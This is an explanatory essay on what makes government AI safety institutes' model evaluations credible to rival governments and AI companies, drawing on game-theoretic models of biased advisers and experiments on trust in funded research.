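# What makes a state-funded AI risk assessment credible to rival governments and skeptical labs

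## State-funded AI risk assessments and the audiences they must convince

Several governments now fund specialist bodies that test advanced AI models, or collect existing research on them, and report how dangerous the models might be. Britain set up the first in 2023, and the United States, the European Union, Japan and others followed. Most readers cannot check the reports. Rival governments and the companies whose models the bodies test also have particular reasons to doubt the findings. Their belief matters more than the general reader's because they decide which models to build and when to release them.

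An American test from September 2025 shows the difficulty. The US government's AI testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the Chinese models were behind on performance, cost and security. The most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request that gets past a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

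The 94% figure in that announcement is a measurement that someone with the same model and prompts could try to reproduce. The quotation is evidence about which answer the testers' superiors wanted. It doesn't make the measurement wrong, but a Chinese official might expect much the same press release whether DeepSeek's models were dreadful or average, in which case the finding would give the official little information.

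### The state assessors

Here, a state assessor is a body that one or more governments pay to test AI models or report on their risks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It reports that it has priority access to top models, but it has no legal power to demand that access.

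The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. It too relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, combines measurement with advocacy: the centre must evaluate American and "adversary" systems, but also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

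The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. One unit handles AI safety, and others promote the industry. Unlike the British and American bodies, the office can compel companies to act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commission's enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, as the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes.

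These three belong to an international network that compares testing methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members; the other seven are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China is not a member.

China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a coalition of universities and research centres that mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. Some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, though the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear, according to the same paper.

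### Testing a model and weighing the research

State assessors produce two kinds of work. A model evaluation tests a particular AI model to measure what it can do or how well its safeguards hold. An evidence synthesis weighs existing research and does no new testing. The best-known synthesis is the international report on AI safety, whose initial findings came out at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Readers of a synthesis can look up the studies behind it, though they have to trust how those studies were chosen and weighed, whereas an evaluation often reports numbers that readers can't find anywhere else.

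To see how those numbers are produced, suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model could help an amateur break into a company's computers. The procedure below follows UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

The testers first write down the path to harm: who the attacker is, what that person cannot do alone, and where a model might help. Then they choose tasks. The least demanding are sets of questions, with the answers marked by a second AI model against a rubric written by human experts. Agent tasks are more demanding. The testers give the model tools and a surrounding program (a "scaffold") that lets it act over many steps, and the model passes if it finds a "flag" they have hidden in a target computer system. Experts may also spend days probing the model by hand. In the most laborious design, some people attempt a task with the model's help, others attempt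 it with existing tools such as a search engine, and the testers compare the results.

Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training and computing power, a step called elicitation. If they put in too little effort, they may report that a dangerous model is harmless. They can also overstate a model's ability by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Even so, the institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near a model's best performance. Finally, the testers compare the scores with a baseline set by human experts, novices or other models. A quick automated round takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, while a deep one with experts and human trials can take several weeks for the testing alone.

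The US centre's test of a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 shows how many choices sit behind a single headline figure. CAISI ran the model on cloud computers with the developer's recommended settings, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to rule out a configuration error. It then used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in five fields. One was PortBench, a software task of the centre's own making and a held-out test, meaning that the questions stay secret so that developers cannot train models on them. To combine the results the centre borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

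pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The centre estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of passes and failures, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving any given task.

Most of this is good practice and none of it is suspicious, but the formula does not determine which tasks belong in the table. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, which is reasonable, though several other weightings would have been too. The model was about two months behind the American frontier on DeepSeek's choice of tests and about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which answers the charge that it picked them to suit the conclusion, at least for readers who believe it made that commitment. Elicitation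 also affects the scores. CAISI acknowledged that its scores on one popular programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets.

### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

An accurate report can still fail in more than one way. The terms usually used to describe these failures come from environmental policy. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied how expert knowledge reaches decision-makers in areas such as water management, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that information must be salient, credible and legitimate at once, a claim repeated in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

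Cash and colleagues define credibility as whether an audience perceives information as "meeting standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy". For a state assessor, this includes whether the audience believes that the finding is accurate and that the testers reached it honestly. Legitimacy is whether the audience sees the process as unbiased, fair and attentive to its interests and concerns. Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is whether the information bears on a choice the audience faces.

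The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked relevance. The parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions its scientists had chosen to answer, and largely ignored it. The early IPCC lacked legitimacy. Its founders had worked hard on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and too little of their point of view.

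All three attributes are judgments by a particular audience, so a report can have them in Washington but not in Beijing. For example, the US centre's DeepSeek test measured, among other things, how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. That is relevant to an American agency choosing software, but a Chinese official is unlikely to accept it as a safety question, however carefully it was measured. The same problem arises in reverse, since Singer and colleagues report that Chinese evaluators test for outputs that their government considers harmful to the national image.

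Strengthening one attribute can weaken another. Separating the experts from officials may raise credibility, but the experts then lose touch with what officials need to know. Including more parties may raise legitimacy but make the science look political. Cash and colleagues drew this scheme from case studies, and they do not claim to know how much of each attribute is enough. It is more useful for identifying what went wrong than for predicting what will. A later review for the British Academy, Oliver and Pearce's *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?* (2023), is consistent with the scheme. It found that using science does not by itself make a policy more trusted, and that people trust institutions they see as competent, honest and fair. However, the review mostly concerned the general public, and a foreign ministry or an AI company has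 more expertise and more at stake.

### What each audience doubts

A rival government starts out suspecting that a national laboratory serves its own nation, and the US centre's written mandate gives it no reason to think otherwise. The centre's record is more mixed. In July 2026, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. An office that wanted only to belittle Chinese AI would not have published this finding, but a suspicious reader will realize that an office seeking a bigger budget for competing with China might have.

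Access to the model is a separate obstacle. A Chinese laboratory that doubts an American finding about GLM-5.2 can download the model and run its own tests, though not the held-out ones. If the finding concerns a closed American model, the laboratory can test at most what the company sells to the public. It is unlikely to get pre-release access, which is a company's permission for an outside body to test a model before the public can use it.

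It is also unclear who in a rival government would have to be convinced. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* describes responsibility in China as spread across ministries, security services and networks such as CnAISDA, with no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI, and finds similar confusion in Washington. Chinese experts have at least said what they would look for. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Andrew Yao, a Turing Award laureate at the university, told a CnAISDA workshop in July 2026 that open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations build trust. Saying so at a workshop takes little commitment and does not bind any ministry.

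A skeptical company may doubt that the assessor knows its model well enough to test it properly. The company trained the model, holds all the internal data and may have tested it for months, whereas the assessor has a few weeks and may only be able to send the model text and read the replies. The company's engineers will notice at once if the assessor does a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities. Cooperating could also hurt the company's business, because a thorough test can delay a launch and an alarming result can bring bad publicity. Information about a model's capabilities is often commercially sensitive, as *AI Safety Institutes* points out, so a leak could help competitors. In return, a government can offer knowledge that the company lacks. UK AISI argues that state-backed testers can draw on national security expertise, and a company that understands its model well may still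 know little about the people who would misuse it.

An institute's competence seems to have some influence on whether companies work with it. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the think tank CFG, reports that some companies said they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. CFG calls this evidence anecdotal, and it dates from 2024, when cooperating with a friendly government was also politically useful.

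Being persuaded also means different things for a rival government and a company. A government can endorse a finding in public, which is rare between rivals because it gives the other side a victory. It can denounce the finding and quietly repeat the test, warn its own agencies against using a model, or send its scientists to agree on a method. A company can fix the flaw, delay a release, or invite the testers back for the next model. Actions are better evidence of persuasion than statements, provided that nobody forced them. If a company repairs a safeguard because the European AI Office might otherwise fine it, the repair doesn't show that the company accepts the finding.

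### Five features that might earn belief

Most audiences cannot judge a technical finding directly. Cash and colleagues observe that they judge it "by proxy", from the process, the people involved and the organisation's record. Four of the five features examined here are such proxies. Repeatability is the exception, since a doubter who can rerun a test needs them less.

- Formal independence is protection written into law, such as fixed terms of office, a protected budget or a duty to publish. An assessor whose head a minister can dismiss has a reason to please the minister, and the British, American and European bodies all sit inside the executive.
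- Published methods let a critic look for an error instead of guessing at a motive. There are limits, because publishing everything would spoil held-out tests and might help people build weapons; the Canadian institute, in work that UK AISI describes, argues for openness with exceptions of this sort.
- Repeatability means that someone else can run the test and get the same answer, so that belief no longer depends on the first tester's honesty.
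- Staffing affects whether a company's engineers take the results seriously. Hiring from the companies helps with that, though it may make the assessor look too close to them.
- Funding determines how much elicitation an assessor can afford and whom it must keep happy. In 2024, by CFG's count, the UK institute had £100 million and funding secured until 2030, while the US centre had $10 million for the year and had to rely on Congress for the next.

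## When an interested source is believed: models of persuasion

A ministry that cannot rerun a test has to judge the report by what it knows about the tester. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have studied this problem with mathematical models in which one party knows something, another has to decide what to do, and the two want different things. The informed party is an interested source, meaning it gains if its audience believes one answer rather than another. These models come from economics, political advice and diplomacy, so applying them to AI testing is an inference.

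### Messages that cost nothing

Cheap talk is communication that the listener cannot check and that carries no direct penalty for the speaker. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender learns a number, such as a measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. The receiver knows the direction and size of the sender's bias.

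Suppose the danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants its precautions to match the danger exactly, while the assessor wants them 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual precautions and the level it wants. If the receiver believed whatever exact number it was given, the assessor would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. The receiver would anticipate this and subtract 0.1, the assessor would then add 0.2, and so on, so the receiver could not rely on exact numbers to learn the danger.

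A vaguer message can still be believed. Suppose the assessor reports only whether the danger is below or above 0.3, and the receiver responds with the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An assessor that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers the low response when the danger is below 0.3 and the high response when it is above, so it never gains by lying. For a bias of *b*, the cut-off is ½ − 2*b*. At a bias of 0.05 the assessor can credibly distinguish up to three ranges, but at 0.25 or more no cut-off works and the receiver learns nothing.

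Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium in their model takes this form, with the sender revealing only the range in which the number lies. Under some further assumptions, messages carry more information the closer the two sides' preferences are. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in one of the proofs, and the theorem still holds. *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reported laboratory support for the main prediction. Less information got through as interests diverged, although senders consistently revealed more than the theory predicts.

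A biased assessor can still be worth hearing, and its coarse rating may be believable where a precise score is not. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that cheap talk generally works and the view that it is never credible. But there is also always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender therefore has no reason to make them informative.

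### A warning from an assessor that may be captured

A rival government rarely knows an assessor's bias as exactly as Crawford and Sobel assume. It is more likely to suspect, without being sure, that the assessor is captured, meaning that the assessor's own government has settled the answer in advance.

Suppose an audience thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's model is dangerous. An honest assessor says "dangerous" 90% of the time when the model is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe. Out of 100 such models, 30 are dangerous and 27 of those get a warning; 70 are safe and 7 of those get a warning. A warning is therefore correct in 27 cases out of 34, so hearing one should raise the audience's belief that the model is dangerous to about 79%.

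Now suppose there is an even chance that the assessor is captured and always says "dangerous". The probability of a warning is then 95% for a dangerous model (half of 100% plus half of 90%) and 55% for a safe one. The calculation becomes

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.55) ≈ 0.43.

The same report from the laboratory now raises the audience's belief only to about 43%. If the audience puts the chance of capture at 90%, belief rises only to 32%, which hardly justifies the cost of the report.

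A captured assessor never reports "safe", so the audience knows that such a report came from an honest one. Belief falls to about 5%, as it would if the audience had trusted the assessor from the start. The report is a finding against interest, meaning a result that the source, given its known interests, would have preferred not to report. Suspicion of the source removes most of the persuasive effect of the answer the audience expected, but it doesn't weaken a finding against interest.

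A second assessor could come from a country that would like the model to be safe. There is an even chance that this one is captured and always says "safe". If it says "dangerous", it must be honest, and its warning alone would raise belief that the model is dangerous from 30% to 79%. If both assessors say "dangerous", belief rises to about 87%. The table compares this with other combinations.

| What the audience hears | Belief that the model is dangerous |
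|---|---|
| No report | 30% |
| "Dangerous" from an assessor known to be honest | 79% |
| "Dangerous" from an assessor that may be captured in favour of "dangerous" | 43% |
| "Safe" from either of these | 5% |
| "Dangerous" from two assessors that may both be captured in favour of "dangerous" | 56% |
| "Dangerous" from two assessors whose possible biases are opposed | 87% |
| "Dangerous" and "safe" from two opposed assessors, each saying what its suspected bias predicts | 30% |

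The last row may be the most familiar in practice. When each side's assessor reports what everyone expected, the two reports cancel exactly and the audience's beliefs don't change.

The 87% figure assumes that the assessors make errors independently. If both run the same flawed test, they will be wrong about the same models. In the extreme case where their results always match, the first warning adds nothing to the second and belief stays at 79%. Lu (2017), who extended the cheap-talk model to several senders with imperfect information, also found reason to consult senders with small and opposite biases, although the receiver in that model never learns the whole truth.

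### Why anyone would choose a biased adviser

In the example above, the possibly captured assessor is no more informative than an honest one. But *The Value of Biased Information* (Calvert 1985) showed that a rational decision-maker may prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one.

Advice has practical value only if it could change a decision. For example, a company might think there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous and be willing to delay the release only if that estimate rises above 85%. A warning from a neutral adviser with the error rates above raises the estimate to only 79%, so the company will release the model whatever this adviser says. Another adviser is inclined towards "safe" and warns only when the evidence is overwhelming, catching 60% of dangerous models and raising a false alarm over 1% of safe ones. A warning from this adviser raises the estimate to about 96%, and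 the company delays. A "safe" from this adviser is less reassuring, since it leaves the estimate at 15%, compared with 5% after a "safe" from the neutral one, but the company would release the model in either case.

Calvert concluded that it is sometimes rational to seek out like-minded advisers, even though doing so can look closed-minded. Myers (1998), in *When Biased Advice Is a Good Thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harm that a neutral adviser's recommendation would not have made clear. As a later paper by the political scientist Andrew Kydd points out, the advisers in Calvert's model make recommendations with fixed probabilities rather than strategically, so the model does not address whether they are willing to tell the truth.

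The kind of bias also matters. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) show that a decision-maker should choose a source biased towards their existing view when biased sources give misleading reports (bias by commission), and one biased against it when they only leave out information (bias by omission). A source that only omits things is most useful if it is keen to pass on the evidence that would change the listener's mind. A company that expects its model to be safe should therefore want a critic who finds and reports every real fault, provided the critic cannot invent any.

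### Caring about the outcome in the right way

When a source chooses its words to get what it wants, neutrality can make it less credible. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, showed this for mediators in international disputes.

In his model, one side holds most of what is in dispute and wants to keep it. Its rival might fight for more, but the first side does not know how costly the rival would find a war. A mediator has some information about this and can share it. If the mediator says the rival is unlikely to fight, the first side concedes less, which raises the risk of war. If the mediator says the rival is willing to fight, the first side concedes more, and the risk falls.

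A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore say "they will fight" whatever it has learned. Suppose, using the values from Kydd's illustrations, that the mediator's information is right 60% of the time and suggests that the rival will not fight. If the first side believes whatever the mediator says, the mediator should expect a 20% chance of war if it tells the truth and about 3% if it lies. The first side can work this out too, so it discounts the warning even when the warning is true.

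To be believed, the mediator must also want the first side to keep what it has. With these values, and if war would harm the mediator and the first side equally, the mediator has to care about the division roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as the first side does. If it cares less than that, it exaggerates the danger to keep the peace, and if it cares more, it is so partisan that it hides real danger to prevent a concession the first side would itself want to make.

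Kydd's examples are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, correctly, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin gave Serbia's leader a similar warning about a NATO invasion, and Serbia accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the difference to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia and Haig's sympathy for Britain. He notes that another scholar disputes this account of Kosovo. Two cases chosen to illustrate a theory are also weak evidence for it. Kydd cites a statistical study of mediation between 1918 and 1988, which found that states challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was their ally. That fits the model, though he concedes that great powers may have achieved this result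 through threats and rewards.

For AI, this suggests that companies have reason to discount warnings from an assessor devoted only to preventing catastrophe, because it would want them to be careful whatever its tests showed. They should find a warning more believable from a body that also wants them to succeed. The US centre's duty to promote American technology could therefore make its warnings about American models more persuasive to labs in California.

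Persuading two rivals at once is harder. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) examines mediators who try to build trust between two parties. In a single round, a mediator with no intrinsic commitment to honesty is credible only if it cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it and does not find conflict too costly. Such a mediator is ineffective if it leans to one side or wants only cooperation. An assessor trying to convince both Washington and Beijing is closer to this case than to Chernomyrdin's, so a country with its own moderate stake in AI would be better placed than one with no stake at all.

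Suitable people are also hard to find in practice. Haig was a good judge of whether Britain would fight because of his long association with British officials, but Argentina didn't believe him for the same reason. Similarly, the people who know a company's models best have usually worked there.

### Evidence the audience can check

The results so far concern claims that the audience has to take on trust. They change when the source can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it, as with a document or a demonstration. Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), independently showed that self-interest can then lead the source to disclose all of its evidence.

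Suppose that every AI company has a safety score from 1 to 10, with each score equally common, and can publish proof of it for free. Customers first assume that a silent company is average, at 5.5, so companies with 6 or more gain by publishing, and they do. The silent ones now average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish as well. That brings the average down to 2, so the companies with 3 publish, and then those with 2. Economists call this process unravelling. Only companies with the worst score have nothing to gain by publishing, so customers are right to assume that a silent company has the worst score.

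This works even if customers trust no one. In Milgrom's version they practise what he calls "extreme skepticism", and their suspicion forces the source to disclose. The conditions are demanding, however. According to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Duke University, the source must always have the information, the audience must know that it does, and disclosure must be free. Milgrom adds that the audience must be able to detect when the source is withholding something, so that even the statement "I have reported everything I know" can be verified.

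*Disclosure models* explains that if either of the first two conditions fails, the audience can no longer assume the worst about silence. Suppose half the companies in the example have never run the test, and nobody can tell which. A silent company is then worth about 4.6 on average, so companies with scores of 5 or more publish and those with 4 or less hide among the untested. State assessors are often in this position because they have good reasons to keep some tests and results secret, and an assessor with an embarrassing result can give the same reasons.

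Milgrom also considered selective reporting to a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The seller reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer should assume that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. A reader should be equally wary of benchmarks missing from an AI evaluation, unless the assessor fixed its list in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Most published test results fall between cheap talk and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this middle ground, where the source can lie but faces a penalty for it. Inventing a number is risky if foreign scientists could check it next month, but much less so if the number is attributed to a classified test of an unreleased model, because exposure is unlikely.

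### What to look for in the evidence

The models lead to three predictions that real cases can test. First, findings against the source's interest should persuade more than expected ones, so an American warning about an American model should carry more weight in Beijing than the same warning about a Chinese model. Second, publishing such a finding should make the assessor's later reports more credible. In the worked example, a single report of "safe" proves that the assessor is not captured, and its next warning then raises belief to 79% instead of 43%. Third, an unwelcome result should earn less belief when little is at stake, because a shrewd government could let its assessor publish one to gain credibility.

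Agreement between assessors with opposed interests should be more persuasive than either assessor's findings alone, and more persuasive than agreement between allies. Standardising AI tests is in some tension with this. A shared method makes results easier to compare, but it also makes the assessors more likely to make the same mistake.

Checkable evidence should be able to replace trust. If the audience runs the honest assessor's test itself and gets "dangerous", its belief reaches 79% whatever it thinks of the original tester. Findings about models that anyone can download should therefore meet less disbelief than findings about closed ones, and critics who can rerun a test should spend more time on the method and less on the tester's motive.

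### Where the models may fail

These predictions assume that everyone agrees which way the source leans, but real audiences often disagree. CAISI's favourable finding on GLM-5.2, for example, is against interest only to a reader who doesn't suspect CAISI of seeking a bigger budget. Suppose the audience puts the chance of capture at one half, as before, but thinks a captured assessor is as likely to favour "safe" as "dangerous". A warning then raises belief in danger to 50%, and a report of "safe" lowers it only to about 16%. Neither result is now against interest, so neither moves belief as far as a report from an assessor known to be honest would.

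Capture can happen without an order. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) shows that, in equilibrium, information supplied to a sufficiently biased policymaker takes on the policymaker's bias. An outsider might therefore find no evidence of interference and still be right to discount the report.

An audience may also benefit from pretending not to believe a finding. A government that publicly accepted it might have to restrict its own companies, and a company might have to delay a product. The models describe what an audience believes, but outsiders cannot observe this, and a public denial is also cheap talk. The American response to the weapons inspectors in Iraq in 2003 suggests that good evidence may not move a government that has other reasons to act.

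Finally, people may not reason in this way. The calculations require an audience to work out what a captured source would have said and adjust by the right amount, but in some laboratory experiments people have reacted too little to advice that ran against the adviser's bias. Resisting a message can also be rational, however. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows that, in a rational model, negative information about a candidate can strengthen a voter's good opinion if the voter is suspicious of the source. Similarly, a Chinese official who thinks that Washington attacks only the models it fears could come away from a damning American report with a higher opinion of DeepSeek.

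## Experiments and surveys on trust in funders and messengers

Models of persuasion assume that readers adjust for a source's motives. Researchers can test this by showing people the same finding with different names attached. The experiments described here used drug trials, food research, economics papers and climate science, and most participants were doctors, economists or members of the American public. They are better evidence of how people generally treat a source with a stake in the findings than of how the Chinese government would read a US government report.

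### Drug trials with the funder changed

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) invented three drugs and wrote 27 summaries of trials supposedly testing them. Science-Based Medicine quotes their methods and results at length. Each drug had three trials, of high, medium and low rigour, and each trial's summary came in three versions. One named no funder, one named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and one named a large drug company with financial ties to the lead author. The researchers approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. Each physician read three summaries, which together covered all three levels of rigour and all three funding versions.

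The physicians could tell good trials from bad ones and were more willing to prescribe a drug when the trial behind it was better. But they trusted company-funded trials less, regardless of how well they were designed. Naming a company as the funder, rather than naming no funder, cut the odds that a physician had confidence in the results by 29%, the odds of being willing to prescribe the drug by 32%, and the odds of rating the trial as highly rigorous by 37%. If half the physicians would have had confidence in a trial with no funder named, about 42% would have had confidence in the same trial with a company named.

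In an experiment with invented drugs, physicians were only half as willing to prescribe a drug from a company's trial as one from an NIH trial. This trust in the NIH may not extend to every state-funded assessor, because the NIH had nothing to gain from the drug's success. An American agency that tests a Chinese competitor's model is more like the drug company, since it has a stake in the result.

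Two European experiments found no clear loss of trust when funding was disclosed. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials that favoured the drug. Compared with no disclosure, naming the funder raised confidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while disclosing both the funder and the trial authors' conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.4. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, but the study was designed to detect only large effects.

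In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) found a similar result among 395 Dutch psychiatrists. The psychiatrists rated an invented trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary said a company had paid for it and 4.76 when it mentioned no company. They also strongly agreed (8.0 out of 10 on average) that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they evidently didn't apply that suspicion to the trial.

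One possible explanation is that Kesselheim's physicians each read three summaries with different funding statements, which made the contrast hard to miss, while the French and Dutch doctors each read only one and were not told that the study was about funding. The groups also differed in country and specialty, so this is a guess. If it is right, the larger American discount is the better guide for state assessors, because a rival government will notice who paid for the test.

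### Company partners and control of the data

A state assessor often cannot test a company's model without the company's cooperation. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, studied how a company's involvement affects a research project's reputation. They told 526 American adults about a planned study of trans fats in food, and 627 others about one on genetically modified grain. Each participant read about one of 15 combinations of partners, drawn from the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-governmental organisation. Participants then rated how fair the research would be, for example whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings.

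Including Kellogg's in a partnership lowered its perceived fairness by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale in the trans-fat study and by 0.73 in the grain study. Including the government agency barely changed perceived fairness, and the university's effect was too small to be sure of. Only the Union of Concerned Scientists clearly raised it in both studies, by 0.41 and 0.27 points, less than half the size of the drop from including Kellogg's. People who thought a partnership was less fair were also less inclined to act on its results or to want the government to pay attention to them.

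In a follow-up, 222 other participants gave their views in their own words. Of those asked about a partnership that included Kellogg's, 77% wrote something negative, compared with 28% of the rest.

So partnering with a government agency did not increase trust in the company, while partnering with an independent group increased it somewhat. That would fit the prediction that people believe partners with opposed interests, but there were only one or two partners of each type, and participants may simply have liked this group.

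In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans, about 1,500 people according to Chicago Booth. Participants rated how much they believed findings from nine papers, then reported how learning of a possible conflict of interest changed their belief. On average, trust fell by 28%. The size of a payment mattered little, since a $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37% and $1 million cut it by 44%. Control over the data, another way for a company to influence research, could matter more.

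| What participants learned about the data | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The data are public | +4% |
| The data are private | −20% |
| The data are private and the result suits the company that owns them | −27% |
| The company kept a right to review the results | −52% |
| The company gave up its right to review the paper | +12% |

Open data raised trust only a little, but closed data lowered it a good deal. The right of review had the largest effect. This matters for pre-release testing because the company controls access to the model. If the company can also review the report before publication, outsiders may discount the findings heavily, even if the company never asks for a change. An assessor could avoid some of this distrust by announcing that companies have no right of review.

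The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Barrios and colleagues told participants the survey was about conflicts of interest and asked directly how much each conflict changed their belief, which encourages people to report a change. The order of the conflicts, from mild to severe, is probably more reliable than the size of the reported changes.

Some discount is reasonable. When Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research, they found that company-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times more likely than others to report statistically significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was much larger in observational studies, where researchers have more room for judgment, than in randomised trials. A smaller discount is therefore reasonable when the method leaves little room for choice, yet the physicians in Kesselheim's study penalised company funding whatever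 the design. Governments have biases too. Barrios and colleagues cite research showing that papers by central bank staff report larger benefits from quantitative easing, a policy that central banks run.

Open methods can only reassure people who look at them. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* points out that the public rarely receives the data or code behind a scientific claim, so people have to decide whether to trust the researchers and institutions making it. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, has a similar limit. Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023), in *Public perception of scientists*, observe that general audiences vary in how they interpret such safeguards. CAISI's advance commitment to its list of tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro is therefore more likely to impress a rival laboratory than a newspaper reader.

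### Messengers who speak against their own side

In the models, audiences who suspect a source discount its findings, except those that go against its interest. The best-known experimental support comes from American climate politics. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) showed people corrections of false beliefs about the scientific consensus and varied the party of the politician who delivered them. UConn Today reports that Republicans who spoke against their party's usual position were more persuasive than scientists. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that this is because such statements are rare and potentially damaging to the speaker. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman, lost a primary election in 2010 after he called for action on climate change.

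Another possible explanation is that Republican voters listened to Republicans because they belonged to the same party. The two explanations are hard to separate within one country but easier to separate between rivals. An American official who warns Beijing about an American model speaks against interest but isn't on Beijing's side. A Chinese laboratory that confirmed an American finding about a Chinese model would be speaking against interest and would be on Beijing's side, so it would be closer to Benegal and Scruggs's Republicans.

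Later work was less encouraging. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested partisan messages and statements of scientific consensus and found that both had limited effects.

The Dutch experiment by Tijdink and colleagues is a more direct test because it varied the result as well as the funder. Half the psychiatrists read that the new drug beat an established one, and half read that it worked no better and had important side effects. If the theory were right, the disappointing result should have been especially believable when a drug company had paid for the trial. The psychiatrists rated it more credible than the good result (5.10 against 4.29 out of 10), but the gap was the same whether or not a company had paid. They seem to have distrusted good news in general. The funder also didn't affect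 their other judgments, so they may not have thought about it at all, which makes this weak evidence against the theory.

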